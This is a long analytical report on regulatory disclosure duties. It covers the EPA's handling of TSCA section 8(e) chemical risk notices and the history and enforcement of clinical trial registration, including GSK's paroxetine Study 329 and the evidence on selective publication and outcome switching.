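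The EPA said that posting the notices was slow manual work that had depended on one person, who retired in December 2018. The colleagues who could have taken over were busy publishing documents about new chemicals, as a previous head of the agency had promised a senator. The agency also said the law did not require it to keep the website up to date, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting 'Critically Important' Chemical Risk Data* (2021). Anyone could still request a notice by email or read a paper copy in Washington, but this helped only people who already knew what to ask for. Businesses that used the notices to make safety decisions were as frustrated as the campaigners.

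Eve Gartner, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, suspected that chemical companies had lobbied for the halt. Companies had objected when the EPA began to publish more chemical names in 2010, but she was inferring the lobbying from their interests. The retirement is enough to explain why posting stopped, but not why the agency left the job undone for three years under two presidents. During that time, the EPA also built an online tool, which staff called the "pizza tracker", that let companies follow their new chemicals through the approval process. The Intercept reported that some of the people who had been posting notices moved to work on it. The agency acknowledged giving the tracking work priority, but denied that it had specifically shifted the funding.

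Two EPA scientists, speaking anonymously, told The Intercept that the notices went into an internal database that was hard to search, and that the people assessing chemicals rarely used them. One called it a "black hole" and said that nobody evaluated the notices. The EPA rejected this account and said that staff reviewed every notice promptly and assessors used them routinely, but it conceded that the database could be cumbersome.

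On 5 January 2022, PEER, a group that represents government whistleblowers, sued to obtain the missing notices (*EPA Tunes Out Industry's Chemical Safety Alarms*, 2022). The EPA resumed posting 20 days later. It presented this as the first stage of a more automated system and did not mention the lawsuit (EPA, 2022). The agency had already promised to deal with the problem when resources allowed, so the suit may only have made it act sooner. It now uploads non-confidential notices automatically.

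Publishing a notice is easier than getting the right person to read it. In October 2025, the EPA (2025) announced that a special team had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices awaiting review and routing to other parts of the agency. The team marked 920 of them as high interest. About 65 contacts across the EPA are now told about relevant notices, and an automated system sends weekly emails.

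This announcement makes the anonymous scientists more believable. At 552 notices a year, 3,000 is more than five years' worth, and nearly a third of them contained something that another part of the EPA might have wanted. Yet in its latest paperwork statement, which covers notices up to two months after the announcement, the agency still says it reviews all notices shortly after they arrive. Both claims could be true if the agency screened notices quickly and the backlog arose at a later stage, but then the screening did little to get urgent notices to the people who needed them.

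### Notices about unnamed chemicals

Even a notice that the EPA posts may not name the chemical. In fiscal years 2006 to 2009, companies claimed confidential business information in nearly 70% of section 8(e) notices, and in more than 40% they claimed the chemical's identity as confidential. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, published these figures from EPA statistics. Its senior scientist, Richard Denison, complained that "the public learns only that some unnamed chemical may be dangerous." In the EPA's case against DuPont, for example, the public settlement papers do not name the chemicals in the three rat studies from 1997 because DuPont claimed their identities as confidential.

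Many of these confidentiality claims should have failed, because TSCA lets a company hide very little of a health and safety study, but the EPA generally accepted them unless someone filed a freedom of information request. *Decades of Out-of-Control CBI*, a document in the Vermont legislature's files, describes an earlier report on TSCA filings in general, which found that companies made such claims more often as they learned that they faced no consequences for unfounded ones.

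For more than 30 years, a company could fully comply with section 8(e) and still keep the public from learning which chemical it was worried about. In May 2010, the EPA announced in *Claims of Confidentiality of Certain Chemical Identities* that it would start reviewing claims that hid a chemical's name in a health and safety study. Industry objected that publishing the names would violate its intellectual property rights. According to the EPA's *Confidential Business Information under TSCA*, the agency also aimed to review more than 22,000 old filings of all kinds in which companies had claimed a chemical's identity as confidential. PCI Magazine's *EPA Releases Formerly Confidential Chemical Information* reported that 577 names had been released since 2009, along with more than 1,000 studies that the public had previously been unable to see or could see only in limited circumstances. The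 share of notices without a name may well have fallen since then, because Congress tightened the rules again in 2016.

### Whether the notices changed anything

GenX is the clearest case of notices contributing to official action, but the action took 15 years. In October 2021, the EPA published an assessment, based largely on studies that DuPont had sent in its notices, that found two closely related GenX chemicals to be very toxic. The assessment was a step towards a health advisory for drinking water. By then, GenX had reached the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina. In 2019, The Intercept searched ChemView for other PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes GenX, and found 40 that companies had reported under section 8(e). The EPA had allowed all of them onto the market, and they were still unregulated in 2021.

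The EPA says it also uses the notices to choose which chemicals to examine, decide when to order tests, issue warnings and write regulations. Its assessors use them to judge untested new chemicals by looking at what a chemical with a similar structure did to animals. This may be the most valuable use, because many substances reach the EPA without any data. It is also hard to trace, since a notice about one solvent may lead the agency to restrict another years later, and no outsider would connect the two. The EPA describes these uses only in general terms and doesn't say how many regulations began with a notice, so we can't tell whether GenX was typical.

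Not every notice should lead to a regulation. The EPA points out that some are short memos with very little data, and that many concern substances not yet in commercial production. Because the threshold for reporting is so low, many notices will be false alarms. This makes it more important to sort them, but the sorting fell behind.

The EPA's best argument for section 8(e) is that companies act on their findings without waiting for a regulation. According to the agency, many have told it that they responded to the data in their notices by warning workers and customers, rewriting labels and safety sheets, changing how they made or handled a chemical, or running further tests. Some stopped producing or using the chemical, temporarily or permanently. If this is common, most of the law's effects could go unseen.

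The evidence that the duty to report changed what companies did is slight. The EPA gave almost exactly the same list of changes more than ten years ago, and neither version names a company or counts how many made each change. The companies were describing how they responded to test results, which they would have had without any duty to report them. To show that the duty made a difference, the EPA would need examples of companies that acted because they had to report. DuPont had such results about PFOA for years without telling the EPA, and the chemical was still in its neighbours' water when Bilott sued.

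## The duty to declare a trial before its result is known

Under section 8(e), a company sees a result before deciding whether the law requires it to report it. DuPont and Elementis both decided that it did not. A duty to register trials applies from the start of a study, before the company knows the result. *The ICMJE and URM*, an article about the committee of medical journal editors that eventually made companies act, says doctors had argued for decades over the need to publish every trial. Rules with real force came only after a scandal over an antidepressant for teenagers.

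### One article from three trials

The FDA approved the antidepressant paroxetine, sold in the United States as Paxil, for adults but never for children. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use if they judge it suitable, so they depend on whatever evidence they can find. In 2002 they wrote about 2.1 million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents, nearly 900,000 of them mainly for mood disorders. These figures come from the New York State Attorney General's *Complaint* of June 2004, which accused the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), of fraud.

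GSK and its predecessor, SmithKline Beecham, had run three trials that compared paroxetine with a placebo in depressed young people. In Study 377, the drug did no better than placebo on any measure. In Study 701, the placebo did better on the main measure. In Study 329, paroxetine failed on both main measures but did better than placebo on several others. In an internal document from 1998, the company wrote that it aimed to manage the release of the data from Studies 329 and 377 "in order to minimise any potential negative commercial impact". The document recommended a full article on Study 329 only.

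That article appeared in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry*, with the psychiatrist Martin Keller as first author and two company employees among his co-authors. It concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for ages 12 to 18. A product manager sent it to the Paxil sales force with a note praising the drug's "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". The note also told the sales force not to use the article with doctors, but the attorney general saw no reason for sending it other than such use. GSK presented some of Study 377 at a medical convention in 1999 but had published neither that trial nor Study 701 when New York sued.

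GSK eventually sent the FDA the full reports of all three trials in 2002, when it sought approval for paroxetine in children with obsessive compulsive disorder. In June 2003 the British regulator advised doctors not to give paroxetine to depressed under-18s, and the FDA made a similar recommendation nine days later. GSK then wrote to British doctors that its trials had failed to show a benefit. According to the complaint, it sent American doctors no such letter and gave an incomplete account to those who asked for information. A duty to report to an agency, as in section 8(e), would therefore not have been enough, because the doctors writing prescriptions needed the results.

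GSK settled in August 2004, paying $2.5 million and agreeing to run an online register for ten years, with a summary of every trial it had sponsored since 27 December 2000. The summaries had to cover side effects, changes of method partway through and trials that ended early, and results were due within ten months of a drug first going on sale (Kondro, *New standard of disclosure*, 2004). Studies 329 and 377 were too old for the main rule, but another clause required GSK to post older studies likely to matter to a doctor's judgement (quoted in Pink Sheet, *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure, Will Post Past Study Results*, 2004).

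The company maintained that it had hidden nothing. A spokeswoman told CBS News that the data had already come out through posters, letters and meetings, and that GSK was settling to avoid a long and costly lawsuit. Another spokeswoman told Kondro that it was settling out of civic responsibility. The payment was less than a twentieth of the $55 million GSK earned in 2002 from American sales of paroxetine for young people with mood disorders. In 2012, the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges. The charges included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents and helping to prepare a misleading article, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

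The register was useful for more than research on depressed teenagers. KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today* reported that GSK planned to start it with the results of 65 trials of its diabetes drug Avandia. Ten years later, *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used the postings to analyse all of the company's placebo-controlled paroxetine trials for both conditions. Earlier reviews had relied on the trials that companies submitted when they first sought approval for an antidepressant.

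### What the 2015 reanalysis found

In 2013 a group of researchers asked drug companies to publish their abandoned trials and correct their misleading ones, and proposed that outsiders do so if the companies would not. GSK declined to correct the article on Study 329, saying that it reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors and was not false or misleading. But GSK gave an outside team access to the data, and *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) presented a new analysis that followed the trial's original written plan, or protocol.

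The trial had assigned 275 adolescents at random to eight weeks of paroxetine, placebo or an older antidepressant, imipramine. One of its two main measures was the fall in each patient's score on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 52. Under the protocol, a gap of four points between drug and placebo would be large enough to matter. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a gap of 1.6 that could easily have arisen by chance. The other main measure, the share of patients who improved substantially, was 67% on paroxetine and 55% on placebo, a difference that could also have arisen by chance.

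Le Noury and colleagues got the same figures for these measures as the company had in its internal report. The 2001 article reached the opposite conclusion because it relied on four other measures, the only ones with statistically significant results. The 2015 team found none of the four in the protocol or its amendments. According to the company's report, they came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which pills. The team repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this plan but never received any. New York's complaint, by contrast, counted three of the four as measures that the company had specified in advance. A dated public entry from 1994, when the trial began, would have shown which measures the company had chosen by then.

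The findings on the drug's harms changed more. The company had filed suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability", a heading that also covered mood swings and crying. The 2015 team reclassified the doctors' original descriptions without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

| Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
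|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The reanalysis also counted events while patients were coming off the pills, and it rated one imipramine case and one placebo case as only possible. One of its authors had testified for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse company documents for a class action. But GSK had reached a similar conclusion in 2003, when it told European regulators that the balance of benefit and risk favoured not treating depressed children with the drug.

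The work was slow because GSK released the patients' original records, about 77,000 pages, only through a remote computer system. The team managed to check the records of 93 patients. Among those on paroxetine, it found 23 harmful events that the company had never copied into its own list.

The article is still in circulation, and other papers had cited it 451 times by October 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal first attached a warning to the article in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, and in April the lawyer was still waiting for the result of the journal's review.

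### How a register exposes a missing result

A company can make a useless drug look good without falsifying anything. Suppose it runs ten trials of a drug that does nothing, and each trial compares the drug with placebo on eight measures of mood. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Half of these chance differences favour the placebo, so each measure has a 2.5% chance of falsely showing a significant benefit from the drug. If the measures vary independently, each trial has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.975⁸) of showing at least one such benefit. Real mood measures overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat.

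Out of ten trials, the company can expect about two to show a good result on some measure. It publishes those two, focuses each article on that measure, and leaves the other eight unpublished.

| What a doctor can find out | No register | Register of trial designs | Register of designs and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials she knows about | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Number of trials whose results she can read | 2 | 2 | 10 |
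| Whether an article switched its main measure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensible conclusion | The drug works | The company may be hiding failures | The drug does no better than placebo |

If a register lists only trial designs, the doctor still can't see the results of the eight unpublished trials. But she knows that the trials exist and when they were due to finish, so she can treat missing results as bad news, as Milgrom's sceptical customer does. A register also makes it harder for a company with bad results to pass for one that never ran a test, as the heater makers could.

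The entry also names the trial's main measure. If the company must judge the trial by that measure alone, the chance of getting a favorable result by luck falls from 18% to 2.5% in each trial, and the chance of getting at least one such result in the ten trials falls from 87% to 22%.

The numbers are invented, but antidepressant makers did publish this selectively. A study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, summarised by Pink Sheet, found that the vast majority of antidepressant trials with results the FDA considered negative or questionable were either never published in a journal or published in a way that suggested success.

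A register works only if the company writes the entry before it knows the trial's result. Otherwise it can register the two successes, name whichever measure came out well, and leave out the rest. The entry also has to be precise, because one that lists only "mood" would fit all eight measures. And someone has to compare the register with the journals. A busy family doctor is unlikely to do this, but a researcher reviewing all the evidence on a drug might. If a public register had listed all three paroxetine trials, such a reviewer could have seen in 2001 that Study 377 had long been finished but not published.

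Registration would not have revealed what the company meant by "emotional lability". As *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* points out, the 2015 team could reclassify the events because it had the patients' original records, which contain far more than a register does.

### From a directory for patients to a condition of publication

Congress created the American register in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, mainly to help patients find experimental treatments. The act covered only trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions. It did not require companies to report results, and it set no fine for failing to register. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, opened the register as ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000.

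In September 2004, about two weeks after GSK settled, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) complained that registration was still largely voluntary and that registers held only a small proportion of trials. Its 11 member journals announced they would consider a trial for publication only if its sponsor had registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that started enrolling after 1 July 2005. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register, and studies of toxicity or of how the body processes a drug were exempt, according to BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004).

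The editors could not fine companies, but they could refuse to publish unregistered trials. A drug maker needs its successful trials to appear in respected journals because doctors trust those journals. It has to register each trial before it knows the result, so it must register all of them to be sure it can publish the successful ones. A company that never intends to publish has no such incentive to register, and the rule does not require anyone to reveal the result of a registered trial.

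The committee also required a register to be free to search online and run by a non-profit organisation, which ruled out company websites such as GSK's. At the time only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified. An entry had to give the treatment and what the trial would compare it with, the hypothesis, the main and secondary measures, who could take part, the key dates, the planned number of patients, and who was paying, according to *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials*. In 2005 the editors adopted a 20-item list from the World Health Organization and warned that they would reject entries with blank fields or "uninformative terminology", according to *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*.

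Companies and researchers at first feared that registration would be a burden and stifle competition, but their response was soon "overwhelming", according to *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008). *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of a Japanese register, found that new entries peaked around September 2005, and notes a similar peak at ClinicalTrials.gov. That was the month of the editors' deadline for existing trials, so much of the surge was probably a backlog. In the Japanese register, new entries then fell below 40 a month and stayed there for about two and a half years. Still, the threat of losing publication made registration normal practice within a year, which the 1997 act had not done in seven, although some journals went on publishing unregistered trials.

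### What FDAAA requires

Congress extended the duty in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA), which made results reporting compulsory as well as registration. The Department of Health and Human Services set out the detailed requirements in a 2016 regulation known as the Final Rule. The law firm King & Spalding's guide, *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), explains how the Act and the rule work together.

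The duty covers trials of drugs, vaccines and other biological products, and medical devices that the FDA regulates. It applies only if the trial assigns patients to a treatment and compares the outcome with a control, which can be the same patients' condition beforehand. The trial must also have a site in the United States, have an FDA research permit, or use a product made in the United States and exported for the study. The law excludes phase 1 trials, the small early studies that mostly test whether a drug is safe enough to continue, as well as small feasibility studies of devices and tests of prototypes. These exclusions protect early commercial plans, but as a result the first evidence of harm in people may come from a trial that the company never had to declare.

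The company, or a lead researcher it designates, must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. This is less strict than the editors' rule, but few trials will have a meaningful result after three weeks. Results are due one year after the last patient is examined or treated for the main measure, even if the company stopped the trial early.

A company can get more time if it asks before the deadline. If the FDA has not yet approved the product, or the company is seeking approval for a new use, it can certify this and delay for up to two more years. If the FDA approves the product sooner, results are due within 30 days. A company can also request an extension for good cause, such as a natural disaster at a trial site or the need to avoid biasing ongoing measurements. In extraordinary circumstances it can ask for a waiver, which it must justify on grounds of public health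 or national security.

The 2007 act required companies to report results only for products the FDA had approved, so a company could abandon a drug after bad trials and never report the results. The Final Rule, which took effect in January 2017, extended results reporting to unapproved products. It also requires companies to post the protocol and the statistical analysis plan with the results, so outsiders no longer have to ask for the kind of document that Le Noury and colleagues never received.

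Posted results must include two tables of harms. The first lists every serious adverse event, such as a death or hospital stay, however rare. It groups the events by the part of the body affected and gives the number of patients in each arm who had each one. The second covers other adverse events that affected more than 5% of patients in any arm. The Final Rule added a count of deaths from all causes. In the 2001 article on Study 329, Keller and his colleagues listed only adverse events that affected at least 5% of patients, a cut-off that can hide a rare but grave harm in a large trial. FDAAA does not allow such a cut-off for serious events. But the sponsor still chooses the terms, so a suicide attempt could appear in the table under a vague name.

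### How the fines work

If a company does not post its trial results, the FDA usually sends a preliminary letter first. It can then issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which goes on the public register and gives the company 30 days to comply. According to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, the FDA can fine the company up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day past the 30-day deadline. These are the amounts Congress set in 2007, before adjustment for inflation.

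The daily fine therefore runs from the FDA's formal notice, not from the date the results were due, and it never starts if the FDA sends no notice. Suppose a company's results were due on 1 June 2020, and the FDA sends it a notice on 1 March 2026. If the company posts the results by 31 March, it owes at most $10,000, although it is almost six years late. If it posts them on 1 May, it can also owe $10,000 for each of the 30 days in April, or $300,000.

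As written, TSCA is much harsher than FDAAA, because its daily violations start at the reporting deadline rather than when the EPA notices. Under FDAAA, a company can safely wait until the FDA sends it a notice, so fines depend almost entirely on the FDA's willingness to send notices, and the agency has not yet collected a fine.

The law also requires the government to withhold grant money from researchers who fail to report federally funded trials, a penalty that matters more to universities than to drug companies. The FDA can seek a court order or recommend criminal prosecution. A company that applies to sell a product must certify that it has met its registration and reporting duties, so a false statement could cause it trouble with an agency whose approval it needs.

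### The European rules

In the European Union, a company cannot lawfully start a drug trial without registering it. The Clinical Trials Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2014 and began to apply in January 2022, requires companies to apply for permission to run a trial through a single EU database, and much of the application later becomes public. The regulation covers phase 1 trials, unlike FDAAA, but not devices.

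The company must post a summary of the results within a year of the trial's end, whatever the outcome, along with a version for laypeople. If it used the trial to apply for permission to sell the drug, it must also submit the full clinical study report within 30 days of the decision or of withdrawing its application. In Study 329, the clinical study report listed seven suicidal patients on paroxetine, while the published article listed five. Under the regulation, each member state sets its own penalties.

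## Whether registration ended the hiding of trial results

The evidence on whether FDAAA worked is much better than the evidence on section 8(e), because outsiders have been counting the missing results in ClinicalTrials.gov for years. About three in ten results that should be in the register are missing, and the FDA has barely used its power to demand them.

### How many results are missing

The first trials under the Final Rule had to report by January 2018. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) made the first full assessment of compliance by sponsors, the companies, universities or other bodies that start and control trials. The researchers concluded that compliance was poor and not improving. They downloaded the whole register repeatedly from March 2018 and used the sponsors' own entries to work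 out which trials the rule covered. They excluded any trial whose entry left this unclear.

In September 2019 the register held 316,342 trials, but only 4,209 were both covered by the rule and due to report. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523 (36.2%). The share reported on time had not risen since July 2018. The median time to submission was 424 days, about two months past the deadline.

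An internal FDA analysis found that 29.6% of the studies "highly likely" to fall under the reporting duty had no results in the register (FDA, 2026). On 30 March 2026, the agency sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded. In some cases, the sponsor may have submitted results that had not yet passed the register's quality check.

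The fall in the share of missing results from 36.2% to 29.6% is weak evidence that sponsors now behave better. The two analyses chose their trials differently. In 2019 even the most overdue trial was only about 20 months late, whereas by 2026 some sponsors had had eight years to catch up. The share would probably have fallen even if no sponsor had become more punctual.

### Who fails to report, and why

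In the 2019 data, DeVito and colleagues found that drug and device companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors, after adjusting for the type of trial. US government agencies did worst, reporting 31.4% of their trials on time. Experience mattered even more, as the odds of ever reporting were 17 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest.

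Newer figures cover companies and universities separately, so they can't be compared directly. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials at seven universities that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in the register, although 69% had led to a journal article. FDAAA probably doesn't cover many of these trials, so the figures reflect usual practice more than lawbreaking. The most encouraging recent figures for companies are for studies that the FDA asks for when it approves a drug. According to RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 report from a society for regulatory professionals, companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and had made the vast majority of the results public. The FDA knows exactly which of these studies to expect, and the companies want to keep their drugs on the market.

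People disagree about why results are missing. When the FDA sent its messages, Marty Makary, then head of the agency, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results." *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), written by two lawyers who advise on FDA rules, replied that this may be true in a few cases, but that most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion over whose job it is, or a sponsor that has gone out of business.

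Most of the 2019 data fit the explanation that sponsors fail to report because they lack staff, rather than because they want to hide bad results. Universities have less commercial reason than companies to bury a bad result, yet they reported less often, and large sponsors with staff for the task did far better than small ones. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. Some of these companies may have collapsed, and some may have had a result they didn't want to publish. A count of missing results can't distinguish these cases, because nobody outside the companies knows what the results were.

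A failure to report trial results can be ordinary. The Canadian company Duchesnay tested its morning-sickness drug Diclegis in pregnant adolescents. In June 2022 it entered results in the register's online system but never completed the submission, according to a letter the FDA sent in March 2026. The effect on doctors treating pregnant adolescents was the same whether the company had hidden the results or forgotten to finish the form.

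### Eight formal notices and no fines

The FDA can press a sponsor in steps that range from a friendly message to a fine that grows daily, but it has very rarely used the later steps.

| Step | How often the FDA has taken it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder message | More than 2,200 sponsors and researchers | 30 March 2026 |
| Preliminary notice | 232 | 2013 to April 2026 |
| Formal notice of noncompliance | 8 | 2021 to April 2026 |
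| Fine | None | Since the 2007 act |

The counts of notices come from Wicks and Clissold. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement lists the eight recipients of formal notices: five companies, a foundation and two doctors. None is a university or one of the world's largest drug makers, and the page shows no fines for any of them. The FDA sent the first notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the act. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

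In February 2023, the *Citizen Petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines North America*, a student-led group that campaigns for access to medicines, asked the FDA to set new enforcement priorities, send more notices, impose fines where appropriate, and publish a list of its preliminary notices. The group wanted at least 250 preliminary notices a year, more than the FDA has sent in total over 13 years.

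The FDA (2024) agreed to publish the preliminary notices, which it had already begun doing, and refused almost everything else. It gave several reasons:

- It has limited staff for compliance work and must put them where they do the most for public health, such as checking inspection reports.
- No software can reliably tell which trials the law covers, so someone has to read confidential files on each one.
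- To impose a fine, it must gather evidence, find witnesses and prove its case at a hearing, after which the sponsor can appeal twice, the second time to a federal court.
- It prefers voluntary compliance, and the courts leave the decision to prosecute to the agency.
- More than 430 inspections since 2017 had turned up few violations.

The points about staff and hearings are fair. The inspections are less reassuring, because if three in ten results are missing and the agency finds few violations on its visits, it is probably visiting the wrong sponsors. As for software, two years later the FDA used an internal analysis to identify more than 3,000 suspect trials and wrote to the people responsible. Those letters were reminders, which don't require the proof that a fine does, but neither does a preliminary notice, in which the agency says only that a trial "appears" to be covered and asks the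 sponsor to check.

Preliminary notices also seem to work. When Ramachandran and colleagues examined 57 of them, the median time until the sponsor submitted the missing information was 22 days, according to RAPS. The FDA called the notices "very effective" in its reply to the petition. Its caution over fines is easier to defend than its failure to send more notices. It has sent about 18 a year, and at that rate it would take more than 150 years to send notices for 3,000 trials.

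The petitioners and the FDA also disagreed about which trials matter most. UAEM wanted to begin with approved products because patients are already taking them. The FDA gives priority to unapproved products because, it argues, doctors can learn about approved drugs from the label and the agency's published reviews, which rest on far more data than a register entry contains. Those sources cover the use that the FDA approved, but they would not have helped with paroxetine, which was approved for adults when the trials that doctors needed to see were in teenagers.

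The agency has since become somewhat more active. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported that the agency sent letters to Duchesnay and another company, Addex, in October. Duchesnay's letter came about seven months after its preliminary notice.

Outsiders have taken on some of the monitoring. DeVito and his colleagues set up the website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. The site names each overdue trial and ranks sponsors, and the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford was still updating it in November 2026.

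### Did antidepressant trials become more honest?

Posting trial results in a register is only useful if it gives doctors a more accurate picture of the drugs they prescribe. The most direct test compares the FDA's files on a group of trials with what doctors could read about them in journals. A company that wants to sell a drug must tell the FDA about all its trials of that drug, including the failures, so the files show what is missing from the journals.

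The psychiatrist Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues made this comparison in 2008 for 12 antidepressants that the agency had approved between 1987 and 2004. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a later commentary. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published all but one of these. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, companies never published 22, and they published most of the others as if they had succeeded. A doctor who read every article would have believed that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

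This made the drugs look better than they were. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* used the same data and found that all 12 drugs were less effective in the FDA's files than in the journals. The drop ranged from 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 41% for nefazodone.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four newer drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. It covered 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Effect size here is the difference between drug and placebo results, divided by how widely patients' scores vary.

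| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Share the FDA judged positive | 51% | 50% |
| Share of negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Companies had become more candid about failed trials, though they still concealed or misdescribed 8 of the 15. The trials succeeded no more often than before. Journals overstated the older drugs' effect by about a third and the newer drugs' by about a fifth.

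Registration is a plausible cause, but the study covers only four drugs, and some of their trials began before the journal editors' rule took effect in 2005. Drug makers also had other reasons to be careful by then. New York had sued GSK, and Turner's first study had embarrassed the industry in a leading journal. Both events also encouraged disclosure, and a comparison of two periods can't separate their effects from that of registration.

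### The disappearance of positive heart trials

A much larger change appeared in heart research. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement for heart disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, funded between 1970 and 2012. They included trials that cost more than $500,000 a year and had adult patients, and 55 published trials qualified. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

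All the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been in the public register before publication. Kaplan and Irvin suspected that researchers had previously measured many outcomes and then presented whichever came out well. Their best evidence is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the later researchers had been free to choose their main measure afterwards, they could have claimed success in about half of these trials, which is close to the earlier trials' success rate.

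The authors tested some other explanations for the fall in the success rate. About 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods, so a shift towards comparing new drugs with good existing ones doesn't seem to explain it. Companies paid for part of the research or supplied the drugs in 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more favourable results. Selective publication can't explain the fall either, because the institute's large trials nearly always get published, and hiding failures would have raised the success rate.

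Other explanations remain possible. Heart patients now get much better ordinary care, which leaves less room for a new drug to help. The institute was also directly involved in designing and running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas independent researchers had started most of the earlier ones. The treatments differed too. Several of the later trials tested vitamins or hormone therapy, which many people had hoped would protect the heart but which did not.

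The dates are a further difficulty. Of the 25 later trials in the paper's list, 18 had received funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, and two had begun in 1991. Most of these trials were therefore well under way when registration began. It could still have stopped researchers from switching measures once they saw the results, but it can't have influenced the trials' original designs. Two of the 25 were published in 2000, which left almost no time for the register to affect them.

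Success is also rare in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 of them, and 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main measure, well below the heart institute's old rate of 57% and well above its new rate of 8%. Kaplan and Irvin said that their design could not establish a cause. Registration probably accounts for some of the fall, but people sometimes wrongly attribute all of it to registration.

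### Whether the sponsor's own drug still wins

A fall in positive results could mean that newer drugs are worse. To avoid this problem, the economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024). Psychiatric drugs suit this method because different companies have often tested the same pair. If the maker of venlafaxine pays for one comparison with fluoxetine and someone else pays for another, the real difference between the drugs should be the same in both.

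In published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 36% more effective when its maker had funded the trial. The advantage was 0.15 on the effect-size scale in the table above, half the older antidepressants' advantage over placebo in the FDA's files. Trial design and the choice of patients explained little of it. Selective publication was a better explanation, and the advantage shrank as registration requirements came in.

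Oostrom compared the same drugs, so her study is better than Kaplan and Irvin's at ruling out a change in the treatments. It shows less clearly whether registration caused the sponsor's advantage to decline, because the requirements began to apply to all companies at roughly the same time, leaving no exempt group for comparison. The advantage might also have declined because many of these drugs lost their patents in the same years, which gave their makers less reason to fund flattering comparisons.

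### Switching the measure after registration

A researcher who has registered one main measure can still write an article about a different one. Journ​al editors and reviewers could catch this in minutes by checking the register entry, but studies comparing articles with their register entries show that they often miss it.

*Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 articles from 2008 about trials in heart disease, rheumatism and digestive disorders. Fewer than half of the trials (147) had been properly registered, with a clear main measure, before they ended. Of those, 46 (31%) had a different main measure in the published article from the one in the register. The researchers could assess the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant finding.

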